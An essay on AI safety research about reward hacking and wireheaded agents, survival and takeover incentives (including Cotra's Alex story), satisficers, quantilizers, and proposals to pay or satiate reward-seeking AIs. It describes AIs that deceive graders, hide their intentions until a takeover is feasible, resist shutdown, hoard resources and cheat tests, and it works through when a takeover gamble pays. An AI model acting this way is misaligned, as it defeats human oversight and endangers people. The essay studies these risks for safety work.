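Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failure is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure only partly supports this, because it is based on results rather than aims. A model that fails a programming test every time gets an error-incoherence of 0 on that test, even if it makes a different mistake on each attempt and has no wrong goal. A model that consistently tries to cheat but succeeds only half the time could look incoherent. The models tested also date from the first half of 2025 and are well behind the best current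 ones.

The more important limit, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that their tasks had clear right answers and they believed the models' training objectives matched what people wanted on those tasks. The paperclip stories are about objectives that don't match. The researchers worry that in such cases greater capability would remove the other errors and leave mainly the bias that comes from the objective itself. They therefore think their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

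## What an agent does once it controls its own reward

Suppose that training has given the factory AI a signal goal, and that it gets into its own memory and sets the counter to the largest number the memory will hold. In Bach's joke, the AI now has a perfect score, so it leaves the steel, the power stations and the people alone. This follows only if an agent with a perfect score has nothing left to do.

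Whether an AI is finished once it controls its own counter depends on what it wants from the counter. If it wants the reading to reach the maximum once, it has nothing left to do. If it wants the reading to be as high as possible for as long as possible, it also has to keep the reading high. The owners will probably reset the counter or replace the AI when they find that the factory has stopped making paperclips, so if this second AI can foresee that, it has a reason to stop them.

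### From reward to survival

Ring and Orseau studied this problem in the second half of their work on the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Their agents had been immortal until then, but now they put each agent's program inside the environment, where outside events could alter it. They also added a survival agent, which scores 1 on each step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

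They argued that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box would behave exactly like the survival agent under these conditions:

- The agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box show a reward of 0.
- The agent can fake its reward and still see the world, because the reward is only one part of what it observes.
- The agent already knows how its environment works and acts optimally in it.

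While its program is intact, the agent shows itself a reward of 1 on every step, since anything less would not be optimal. If something turns it into the simpleton, its reward is 0. The survival agent scores itself the same way and looks equally far ahead, so the two agents make the same choices.

The result is less rigorous than a theorem, and it is much easier to reach because only two programs are possible, whereas real damage comes in degrees. But Ring and Orseau thought that it applied more generally, and that real reinforcement learners able to control their own inputs could behave like survival agents in reasonable circumstances.

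The comparison with rats and drug addicts doesn't hold for the second condition. An addict's habit impairs his judgement, but this agent has to fake only one number and can keep watching for danger. The prediction-seeking agent, however, has to replace everything it sees with something predictable. This leaves it unable to see danger, and it makes some prediction errors whenever it looks at the real world.

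Wanting to survive does not necessarily make an agent aggressive. Ring and Orseau suggested that the goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place before using the box, and could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A survival agent can also be timid. If an action has caused its program to vanish for a step, it may eventually stop trying that action for good, even if the action has since become harmless.

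Whether an agent tries to survive also depends on the range of rewards its designers choose. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) treated death as the point after which an agent receives no more inputs. They proved that, for the ideal agents they studied, this is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. An agent whose rewards run from 0 to 1 will therefore avoid any action that is certain to kill it. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, making them all negative, the same agent will seek death, because 0 is now higher than any reward it could get by staying alive.

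This suggests a way to make a wireheaded agent harmless. If its rewards ran from −1 to 0 and it had fixed its reward at 0, it would get the same total whether or not someone switched it off, so it would have no reason to resist. But this works only if the agent values being off at exactly 0. Martin and colleagues also warned that the systems people build may behave differently from the ideal agents in their analysis.

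### Guarding a perfect score

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers an AI told to maximise the total of its future reward signal, with later reward counting for less. Programmers could easily write this goal down, unlike "make people smile". The AI takes over its own reward circuit and holds the signal at full strength. In a 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal scholar John Danaher compares it to a junkie who puts great effort and ingenuity into getting the next fix. The AI likewise uses every resource it can get to secure its reward. Bostrom calls this "infrastructure profusion", in which a system builds something enormous to serve a goal that looks simple.

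Extra resources can't strengthen a signal that is already at its maximum, but they can help it last. The AI could use them for spare parts, back-up power and defences against anyone who might turn the signal down.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached the same conclusion about the agent that holds a piece of paper in front of its camera. In the version in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent gets reward when its camera detects a smile, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. It can still think clearly, and it might eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. Cohen adds that it could always use more energy to protect its sensors better, even from a comet. People also need energy, for example to grow food, and Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to win the competition for it.

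An agent that cares only about its reward signal has no other use for its resources, so even a minute improvement in security is worth any energy it can get safely. Spending that much on protection from comets sounds absurd because people have other uses for their money. A householder stops at two locks, for example, because they would rather spend the price of a third on something else.

But getting the energy may not be safe. Seizing a power station would alert people who had so far left the agent alone, so a weak agent would do better to wait, as would a weak paperclip maximiser.

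### The bear and the fish

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares such an agent to a bear. A trainer teaches a cub to behave by giving it fish. When the cub has grown into a grizzly and understands its own strength, it realises it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, and it no longer has much reason to care what the trainer wants.

An AI that wants reward could make a similar discovery. Whenever it was rewarded, whatever the work, a high number went into a particular place in a computer's memory. If the AI understands this, it can conclude that it would get reward by writing the number there itself. It could then have the maximum reward at every moment, not only when it had pleased someone. It could work this out without ever having tampered with anything during training.

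Bengio and colleagues argue that people might notice the tampering and switch the AI off. Its computer would also need electricity and replacement parts for as long as the AI wanted reward, so the AI might want control of much of the economy. On this account, the danger begins before the AI tampers with its reward, because people would stop it if it acted too soon, which gives it a reason to behave well and hide its intentions until it has a workable plan for taking over.

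The bear illustrates the first half of this argument better than the second. A grizzly that has taken the fish eats until it is full and leaves, without trying to take control of the river. The AI would go further only if it wanted unlimited reward, which Bengio and colleagues assume when they describe it as adding up reward until the end of time. But their own description of ordinary reinforcement learning allows for discounting, which makes distant reward count for less. The argument also assumes that training has produced something that wants reward, which Turner disputed. Because Michael Cohen worked on both this argument and the one about the camera, the agreement between the two adds little independent support.

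### Alex takes control

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) illustrates the argument with a story about a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of difficult task, with rewards that depend heavily on human judgement. Alex understands how its training works and what mistakes its graders tend to make, so it scores best by appearing honest and obedient and deceiving the graders whenever that increases its reward. The damage is limited while Alex stays in the laboratory.

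Magma then puts a huge number of copies of Alex, perhaps millions, to work on research. The copies design better chips and AI software, which allows Magma to run more and cleverer copies. Soon Magma's staff struggle to keep up, like someone from 1700 watching a speeded-up film of everything that has happened since. The staff can still reward Alex, but only for crude signs of success such as rising profits.

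At this point Alex could get more reward by taking control than by pleasing people. Magma can't always give it the maximum reward, because training works only if better results earn more. If Alex controlled the rewards, it could give itself the maximum permanently. As Alex's copies become more powerful, they become more likely to succeed in taking control, and eventually trying has a higher expected reward than continuing to please people.

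Cotra's argument does not depend much on what "reward" means to Alex. If Alex cares about a number in a data centre, it could seize and defend the building. If it cares about certain people entering a high number, it could take them hostage. If it cares about those people believing it has done well, it could control everything they see. Punishing an early attempt at any of these might not help, because Alex could learn to wait until it was sure to win.

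Cotra's story assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to make a model that could defeat humanity, and that the companies take only basic precautions. Under those assumptions, she thought a takeover more likely than not. She assumed the racing and the lack of further precautions to simplify the question, not because she believed in them, and she thought events very unlikely to follow the story exactly. She also expected Alex to seek control if it wanted something other than reward, since most goals would be easier to achieve outside Magma's control.

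The story needs more support, though, for the assumptions that a reward-seeking Alex would care about reward far into the future and that its copies would act as a team.

### How much would it gamble?

The importance of the distant future is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the factory AI has fixed its reward at 1 a year, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that it will lose the reward for good. If it took control of its surroundings, that risk would fall to 0.1 per cent. The value of its future reward is:

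value = 1 ÷ (hazard + discount rate)

The hazard is the yearly risk of losing the reward. The discount rate here measures impatience. At 0, reward in a thousand years counts as much as reward today. At 0.5, reward a year from now counts about 61 per cent as much.

An AI that doesn't discount the future values its present position at 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. Taking control would raise this to 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, an attempt that fails with probability p is worth (1 − p) × 1,000. This is more than 100 as long as p is below 0.9, so the AI would accept almost a 90% chance of losing a reward that was already quite secure.

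| Discount rate | Value without control | Value with control | Highest acceptable chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 90.9 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.961 | 1.996 | 1.8% |

At a discount rate of 0.5, the AI would make the attempt only if its chance of failure were below about 1.8 per cent. Even perfect safety would be worth only 2, and the AI already has most of that.

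At a discount rate of 0, by contrast, each tenfold cut in the hazard makes the future ten times as valuable, so the agent always has a reason to build a stronger fortress. This fits the theorem that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. Turner speculated in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that such agents would tend to seek nearly all available resources.

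Discounting matters more here than it did for the paperclip maximiser's space probes, because the wireheaded AI would risk reward it is getting now for safety that will mostly be useful later.

Even an impatient AI could be dangerous. Discounting limits the risks it will run, but it would still take resources it could get without risk. A machine far more capable than any human might be 99 per cent sure of winning, and it would then try even at a discount rate of 0.5.

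It would also gamble much more readily if it were in danger. Suppose the owners are about to replace it, so the hazard is 1 instead of 0.01, or about a 63 per cent chance of losing the reward within a year. At the same discount rate of 0.5, its present position is worth only 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.667, while control is still worth 1.996. It would accept a two-in-three chance of losing everything in an attempt to take control. The AI's willingness to leave its owners in charge therefore depends on how likely they are to replace it, and they have little reason to keep a factory AI that has stopped making paperclips.

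These calculations depend on the risk the agent believes it faces. Martin and colleagues proved that the longer AIXI, the ideal learner, survives, the more confident it becomes that it will keep surviving if it carries on as before, whatever the true danger. It may still believe that doing something else would kill it. An agent like this might see little to gain from a takeover and a lot to lose. But the proof describes what AIXI believes in the very long run, and a factory AI that had read its owners' plans to replace it would have more immediate evidence of danger.

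### When the settled agent stays harmless

An agent that controls its own reward is likely to leave people alone if nobody is about to interfere with it and it either cares only about the near future or discounts later reward heavily. The same goes for an agent whose reward ends with its task. Suppose the AI in the example doesn't discount at all, but its reward will stop after a year whatever it does. The highest chance of failure it would accept falls from 90 per cent to about 0.45 per cent. If its task lasts only a day, the figure is about one in 81,000. Katja Grace's reading guide, *Superintelligence 12*, likewise lists short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil among the things that should make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile.

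A short planning horizon is not quite the same as a reward that ends. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner plans a fixed number of steps ahead, but that window moves forward as it acts, so it never reaches a final step at which survival stops mattering.

Takeover is also less likely if copies of an agent don't share an aim. One copy may be too weak to take over by itself, and if each wants only its own reward, none has an automatic reason to help the others.

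Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) gives reasons to think that real reward-seekers might meet these conditions. A reward-seeker in the usual sense wants reward for the task it is doing now. Training has only rewarded it for fairly immediate results, so it may not care what happens years later. One copy would report another for misbehaving if that earned it a reward. A short task may also allow too few actions for a takeover. Unlike a schemer, which can wait for years, a reward-seeker has to act during the current task, so developers would probably notice some misbehaviour early.

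This is a serious objection to treating every reward-seeker as another Alex. But several of the conditions depend on how people train and use the system, so they could change. Redwood Research says the danger from a reward-seeker depends a lot on how large it believes its current task is. A copy told to advance the whole field of AI has far more time and scope than one told to fix a single bug. Developers have good commercial reasons to give their systems longer tasks, lasting memories and ways to work together.

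An agent's desire for reward may not last. Once a system is deployed, it may no longer receive training or reward, and it is unclear what a reward-seeker would then want. It might adopt a more ambitious goal after reflection. Redwood Research worries that this could happen in just one copy and then spread through shared memory or messages. A copy with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit others, while copies that want reward for the present task have much less reason to protect that preference from change. The ambitious copy could also win them over by promising them reward after a takeover, which would take very few resources to provide.

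Redwood Research also shares Cotra's worry that punishing early misbehaviour could favour systems that wait longer before misbehaving, which would remove the warning signs without fixing the problem.

Redwood Research somewhat doubts that wanting reward on one task would lead a system to take over the entire world. But it thinks a vastly superhuman reward-seeker probably would not stay under human control, because taking even a small reward by force might be more reliable than trusting people to provide it. This fits the calculation above, in which a short horizon lowers the chance of failure that the AI will accept, but never to zero. So reward-seekers are probably less dangerous than equally capable schemers, but this difference offers the least protection when the AI is most capable.

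A reward-seeker could also do serious harm without seizing anything. Redwood Research's main near-term worry is that such systems will try to do well only where someone can check their work. People who rely on them for AI safety research may get work that looks excellent but is wrong.

### A hackable reward as a safety valve

In online discussions of AI safety, some people have concluded from Bach's joke that a hackable reward would act as a safeguard. They argue that developers have to train a superintelligence, so it must pass through less capable stages first. If the system learns to hack its reward when it is only moderately clever, it has no reason to become any cleverer, and training stalls before it can threaten anyone.

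A little safety work might therefore be more dangerous than almost none. Making a system less able or less willing to tamper with its reward could stop it from settling for that instead of transforming the world, while leaving its goals wrong.

The usual objection is that an agent that had hacked its reward would defend it. This objection is weaker against the safety valve than against Bach's original claim, because a moderately clever system in a laboratory may be unable to defend its reward. It might not even understand that it is part of the world it is changing, and could wreck itself by accident.

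A defender of the valve can also suggest that the AI could deceive itself, which would be easier than conquering the world to make its reward safe. It could alter its own predictions so that it felt certain of surviving. But it would have to decide on this using its current predictions, and it would foresee that feeling certain wouldn't keep the owners out of the building. As with changing a goal, an AI might do this by mistake, but not if it could foresee the result.

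The valve could also fail if the system, before tampering with its own hardware, wrote a second program to keep the current flowing in its reward wire. If the tampering then destroyed the first system, the second program would still have a goal about a wire in the outside world. It could repair, power and guard the wire indefinitely, and it would have no reward of its own to hack.

The valve's greatest weakness is that AI developers want their systems to do useful work. If a system only feeds itself reward, they will switch it off, block that route and train another, whether or not they care about safety. They could repeat this until they had a system that either didn't hack its reward or did so without their noticing.

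## Satisficing and other ways to stop at enough

The owners of the paperclip factory would be happy with an AI that made the clips they asked for and then stopped, but not with one that faked its score and stopped. People often work by stopping at enough. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced the word "satisfice" in 1956 for what people do when they can't examine every option. They set a standard and take the first option they find that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, usually decides on an acceptable price and sells to the first buyer who offers it. The standard can rise if good offers come easily and fall if none come.

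Simon was describing minds with limited time and knowledge. A superintelligence would have much less need to save effort, so its designers would have to build in this kind of restraint.

### Three machines that might stop at ten

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that meets a set threshold, without looking for the best one. People writing about AI use the word for at least three designs, only two of which fit that definition. Suppose the owners want ten paperclips.

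- A capped maximiser gets no extra utility from clips beyond the tenth, but it still picks the action with the highest expected utility.
- A threshold agent values every clip, but it accepts any plan that would produce at least ten on average.
- A search-and-halt agent considers plans one at a time, carries out the first that passes its test and then switches itself off. It is the most like Simon's house seller.

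A reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong's essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) suggests a gamble that the first two agents would treat differently. A plan has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise produces none. The threshold agent would accept it because it yields ten clips on average, even though it would almost certainly produce nothing. The capped maximiser would much rather make ten clips in the ordinary way. If both plans passed its test, the search-and-halt agent would choose whichever it thought of first.

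### Counting to ten for ever

A cap on the number of clips doesn't limit the resources a machine might use. *Superintelligence 12* summarises Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can still become more certain that there are ten, and it always prefers that to doing nothing.

Say that its utility is 1 if ten clips exist and 0 if they don't. After one count it is 99.9 per cent sure, and each further check halves the remaining doubt. After k further checks:

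EU = 1 − 0.001 × (1/2)ᵏ

Ten checks of the paperclip count reduce the machine's doubt to about one in a million, and twenty to about one in a billion. Each further check reduces the doubt but never removes it, and the machine has no other goal, so it keeps checking. It might acquire better scales, then computers to work out whether its memory is faulty, then guards to stop anyone from bending a clip. A machine that only had to be 95 per cent sure would stop after the first count.

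Penalising the machine for effort works better here than it did for the unlimited maximiser. If the penalty for each check is a millionth of a unit of utility, the machine makes nine further checks and stops, because the tenth would add slightly less utility than the penalty subtracts. After the first count, no scheme could add more than 0.001, so the machine would reject any scheme with a larger penalty. But the penalty has to cover everything the machine sets in motion. If it covers only the machine's own electricity, the machine could avoid it by building a second machine to do the counting.

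One reader of *Superintelligence 12* proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without stopping the world from going on as usual. He argued that anyone who could specify "ten paperclips" could specify the rest too. This is plausible if the machine follows English instructions as people mean them, but then a plain request for ten clips would probably be enough. If the designers have to define the goal themselves, "going on as usual" is much harder to define than "ten paperclips", because it covers nearly everything except the clips.

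### What a threshold permits

The machine with the 95 per cent threshold could bend ten pieces of wire and count them. It could also seize every factory on the continent, make a trillion clips and be almost certain that at least ten were sound. Both plans meet the threshold, so the threshold gives the machine no reason to prefer the small one.

The outcome then depends on how the machine chooses among acceptable plans. If it picks the plan most likely to succeed, it is a maximiser again. Choosing at random isn't obviously safer. The simplified Pac-Man game from the power-seeking theorems has three endings, including immediate death, worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Suppose a satisficer picks at random between the two worth at least 5. Averaged over all six ways of assigning the rewards, it chooses immediate death a third of the time, as often as a maximiser would.

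The search-and-halt agent's choice depends on the order in which it considers plans. If it starts with what factory workers normally do, it will probably think of making paperclips from wire before it thinks of converting a continent into them. Most of its safety then comes from the order of the plans rather than from its willingness to settle.

### Would a satisficer become a maximiser?

Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to change itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximiser. If U is the utility in question:

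E(U, if there is an agent maximising U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U)

The inequality holds because a satisficer sometimes takes a worse action than a maximiser would. If the satisficer's task is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it could rewrite itself as a maximiser, which would then do the task. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless they have exceptionally good rules against rewriting themselves this way.

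A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to change. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. She is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses them she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is:

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5

A maximiser would hold out for the ten and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Sally can reach her threshold only by becoming a maximiser or by committing to a complete strategy before the toss, and in the second case she would still be acting just like a maximiser.

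The example works because Sally's threshold is the highest anyone could reach. If her threshold were only 8.5 clips, she could remain a satisficer. Armstrong's inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable plan whenever staying a satisficer is, but not that a satisficer would prefer it. "Satisficers don't mind becoming maximisers" would be a more accurate title, though it is still worrying if an agent doesn't mind becoming a maximiser.

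Armstrong made an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser. The exception could be large, since a factory's owners have good reason to switch off a machine that has just removed its own limits. The argument also doesn't apply to the capped maximiser. Suppose it can have twenty clips for certain or a 90 per cent chance of an astronomical number. With its utility capped at ten, the certain clips are worth 10 and the gamble is worth 9. An uncapped maximiser would take the gamble, so the capped machine would do worse by turning into one.

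A satisficer could leave itself unchanged and build a maximiser to make the paperclips. The maximiser would keep making them even after there were enough to meet the satisficer's goal.

Requiring the satisficer to stay above its threshold permanently doesn't solve the problem. In reply to one such suggestion, Armstrong said that the machine would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it was satisfied, because its estimate could not fall without new information.

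### A utility function that levels off

The designers could instead keep a maximiser and make each extra clip worth less. When utility was simply the number of clips, the factory AI preferred a one-in-ten chance of 10²⁰ clips to a certain 10⁹. Suppose its utility for n clips is now:

U(n) = n ÷ (n + 10⁹)

This rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The AI's two plans are now worth:

EU(factory) = 10⁹ ÷ (10⁹ + 10⁹) = 0.5

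EU(bid) = 0.1 × 10²⁰ ÷ (10²⁰ + 10⁹) ≈ 0.1

The AI keeps the factory running, and would do so even if the prize were infinite. It makes the bid only if its chance of success is above about one in two, whereas the threshold before was one in a hundred billion.

This protection depends on how much the AI can get honestly.

| Clips from honest work | Utility | Chance of success above which the AI makes the bid |
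|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10⁹ | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.99 | 99 in 100 |

An AI that already has plenty of clips has little to gain from more and a lot to lose, but one that makes only a million is still nearly as reckless as before. The designers therefore have to scale the utility function to the number of clips the AI can realistically expect to make.

Even a well-chosen scale doesn't protect people from an AI that is sure to win. Its utility function assigns no value to people, and every extra clip still adds a little utility, so it would take any resources it could get without risk. As the ten-paperclip machine showed, an agent close to its maximum can also always use more resources to become more certain. Bounding the utility does remove the appeal of long shots, which matters most while an AI is too weak to be confident of success.

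Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, makes use of that period. They propose training AIs to treat extra money and computing power as worth less and less, whatever their final goals turn out to be, and then paying them to cooperate. In their main example, an AI with w dollars has this utility:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and that people have a 51 per cent chance of keeping their promise to pay. A successful rebellion would give it practically unlimited wealth, which has a utility of almost 1, so rebelling is worth about 0.5. A payment of x dollars is worth at least as much if:

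0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) ≥ 0.5

That takes about $394. If the AI discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a wage of roughly 10 cents a day would be enough. An AI that valued money in direct proportion to the amount would want more than half the universe.

An AI can also be too cautious. If a small sum is nearly as good to it as a fortune, it may choose a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 over a 51 per cent chance of earning $394 by cooperating. Getting a much less cautious AI to cooperate might cost $3.94 million, but Thornley and MacAskill think that could still be affordable for superintelligent work. No payment is enough, however, if the AI is more confident of rebelling successfully than of being paid. They accept that this might be true of extremely powerful AIs, and hope to make deals with weaker ones first.

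### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a way of making satisficing precise. The agent needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source, such as a human worker. It also needs a number q between 0 and 1. It then works like this:

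1. Rank all the actions in the base distribution by expected utility.
2. Keep the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and discard the rest.
3. Pick one of those at random, keeping their relative probabilities.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the worker. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to choosing the best action the worker might conceivably take.

Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as before. The same limit applies to any harm that the utility function leaves out:

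expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base distribution ÷ q

Suppose a human manager asked to increase production has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a disastrous plan, which would also make the most clips. A maximiser would always choose that plan, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in 10,000 times. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which plan is disastrous, or why. Taylor proved that no other method is better at limiting harm in this sense.

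A quantilizer could also avoid Armstrong's problem. Handing the work to a maximiser is a good way to satisfice, but a quantilizer would rarely do it if people rarely do. This safeguard is weaker if the base distribution comes from engineers at an AI company, who routinely build powerful optimisers.

One chance in 10,000 is still a lot if the harm is human extinction. A quantilizer that took this risk every day would have about a 3.6 per cent chance of disaster in a year, and about 63 per cent over 10,000 decisions. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly. An agent that chooses one long plan at the start avoids this repeated risk, but a plan made of ordinary steps can still be very unusual as a whole.

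The size of the harm matters as well as its probability. Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee applies when there is a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action's true value. If the proxy could be wrong by any amount in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple environments, each with a misleading score. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its score by leaning forward. A system trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. In another, a pinball player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat the maximisers on the true objective in all three environments. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01,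 and did slightly worse in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, so it was a poor guide to where the method would help.

Nobody has an established way to train a powerful quantilizer, and Forethought calls this an open problem. A rough substitute is to have a language model suggest 100 plans and then carry out the best one. Any given plan is then at most 100 times as likely to be carried out as it would be if the model had suggested only one. This protection is only as good as the model's suggestions, though, and a model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning may no longer be a good stand-in for a cautious person.

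Someone also has to choose q. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that optimising an imperfect objective hard enough can make results worse by the standard people care about, and that nobody can tell in advance where this will start. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, but their argument also implies that no one knows exactly where to put it.

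### Aiming for an amount

Aspiration-based designs give the agent an amount to aim for, with no reward for exceeding it. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and several collaborators have been developing such agents since 2023. Suppose the owners want ten clips on average, and the machine has one plan that produces four and another that produces twenty. It can pick the larger plan with probability p, where:

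4 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 10

This gives p = 0.375. In a longer task, the agent works out the lowest and highest totals it could expect from each new position and sets a new target between them, so that its overall average stays at ten.

There are usually many ways to hit the target, and the agent can choose the one that changes its surroundings least or stays closest to familiar behaviour. This addresses the main fault of the threshold agent, which had no reason to prefer the small plan.

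The additional criteria are essential because an agent that cares only about the average number of clips it makes could meet a target of ten with a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of making 10²⁰. A preference for predictable results would rule out that gamble. But the designers still have to define a small change to the world, which was also the difficulty with telling the ten-paperclip machine to disturb nothing.

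### Do language models know when to stop?

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can keep to a target without exceeding it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple text-based tasks. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. Some tasks involved homeostasis, or keeping a quantity near a healthy level, as a body does with its temperature. The models saw their reward after every step, and it fell if they went too far above or below the target.

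Both models largely succeeded at controlling one quantity but had much more trouble with two. In one trial, the second quantity was about 300 units above its target by step 30, and GPT-4o mini then added 15 more units, then 20, then 25. It kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until by step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time and the quantity was nearly 11,000 units above its target. The first quantity stayed within a few units of its target for most of this time.

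In another task, the models divided up to ten units a step between two goods, each of which became less valuable as they collected more of it, so an even split was best. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with an even split but was putting everything into the first good by step 11, and it finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. A hint about balance helped considerably, but GPT-4o mini still ended one trial with 125 units of one good and 1,105 of the other.

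Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models look bounded on the surface but are still biased towards unlimited maximisation of a single objective. The results don't establish this. A model that wanted as much reward as possible would have stayed near the target, since overshooting reduced its reward. Doses of 15, 20 and 25 look more like the model continuing a number pattern, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that the model may be imitating its own earlier actions. Some trials went well to the end, and the paper reports no overall failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta softened one finding in a later post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, where they wrote that the models only sometimes neglected the other quantity in the homeostasis task.

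Both models were small and are now old, but some newer ones also misjudge when to stop. *SimulCost* (2026) tests models on choosing settings for physics simulations, where every attempt uses computing time. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases where a model had an acceptable result early but kept looking for the best one, despite clear instructions that each attempt added to the total computing time. They also found cases where models stopped too soon. This looks more like poor judgement about what is good enough than a consistent tendency to maximise.

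A model can fail to stop without being a maximiser, and it may do similar damage if it controls something important. Unlike a maximiser, it has no reason to resist if someone tries to stop it.

### Giving an AI the score it wants

Some AIs may want things that developers can easily provide. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes giving a reward-seeking AI its reward, as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers. The post compares this to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies make sure people can get food honestly.

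Redwood Research applies the idea to Alex, the model that takes over the company Magma in Cotra's story. Suppose Alex wants a training update computed with a reward of 1, and doesn't care whether anyone uses the updated model. Magma could compute that update after each task, discard the updated model, and add a small bonus for good work. Alex would then have little to gain from seizing control.

To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the payment until the AI had no clear preference. If all its unintended wants are cheap ones, it should then attempt a takeover only if:

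chance of success > 0.99 × chance that the developers keep paying

An AI that is 90 per cent sure its developers will keep their word would rebel only if its chance of success were above 89 per cent. Like Forethought's wages, the arrangement depends on people being more likely to keep their word than a rebellion is to succeed.

Such an AI might lie about what it wants, or be so powerful that it feels certain of winning. Redwood Research says that satisfying an AI's easily satisfied wants won't control AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. Satisfying them could even be harmful if an AI also has larger ambitions. If these wants supply 90 per cent of an AI's unintended motivation and a desire for power supplies the rest, the desire for power will dominate once the other wants are satisfied.

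A contented AI may also be lazy. If the desire for a high score keeps a model working after its code has failed ten times, a guaranteed score might lead it to give up. But Redwood Research hopes that some work would improve, especially safety research that people find hard to check, because a model with nothing to gain from impressing its graders might concentrate on being right.

### Building a spillway

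An AI may cheat out of a collection of habits rather than a single desire that developers could satisfy. A second proposal, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, therefore suggests creating such a desire. A spillway carries excess water safely past a dam. Before reinforcement learning starts, developers would teach the model to want a good score on its current task and to stop caring once it has one. If faulty tests later reward cheating, training should strengthen this limited desire instead of something worse, such as a desire for power. When people use the model, developers would satisfy the desire by telling the model that its score will be 1 whatever it does.

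The score in this proposal is whatever the developers' scoring rule would give the work, even if a different number is recorded. Similarly, a student can be proud of an excellent essay even if the teacher writes down the wrong mark. The AI therefore has no stored number to seize and defend, provided that it believes what the developers tell it.

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports the first results, from experiments on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained it on invented documents about an AI called PRISM-4 that has this desire for a score, and then on 200 examples of PRISM-4 deciding to cheat because its desire was unsatisfied. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on 93 programming problems that each had one incorrect test. A correct program would fail, but the model could pass by copying the expected answers into its code.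 Finally, the researchers told the model that its score was guaranteed and gave it new problems.

They compared this with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to cheat during training so that it learns to cheat only on request.

| Training method | How often the model cheated afterwards |
|---|---|
| Spillway, with the 200 examples | About 10% |
| Spillway, without the examples | About 100% |
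| Inoculation with a general instruction to cheat | About 50% |
| Inoculation that named the exact method of cheating | About 0% |

The comparison gives the spillway an advantage, because the inoculated models had no extra training beforehand. The 200 examples also showed the same kind of cheating the model would encounter later, whereas real developers might not know what kind to expect. The researchers held back only ten problems for the final test.

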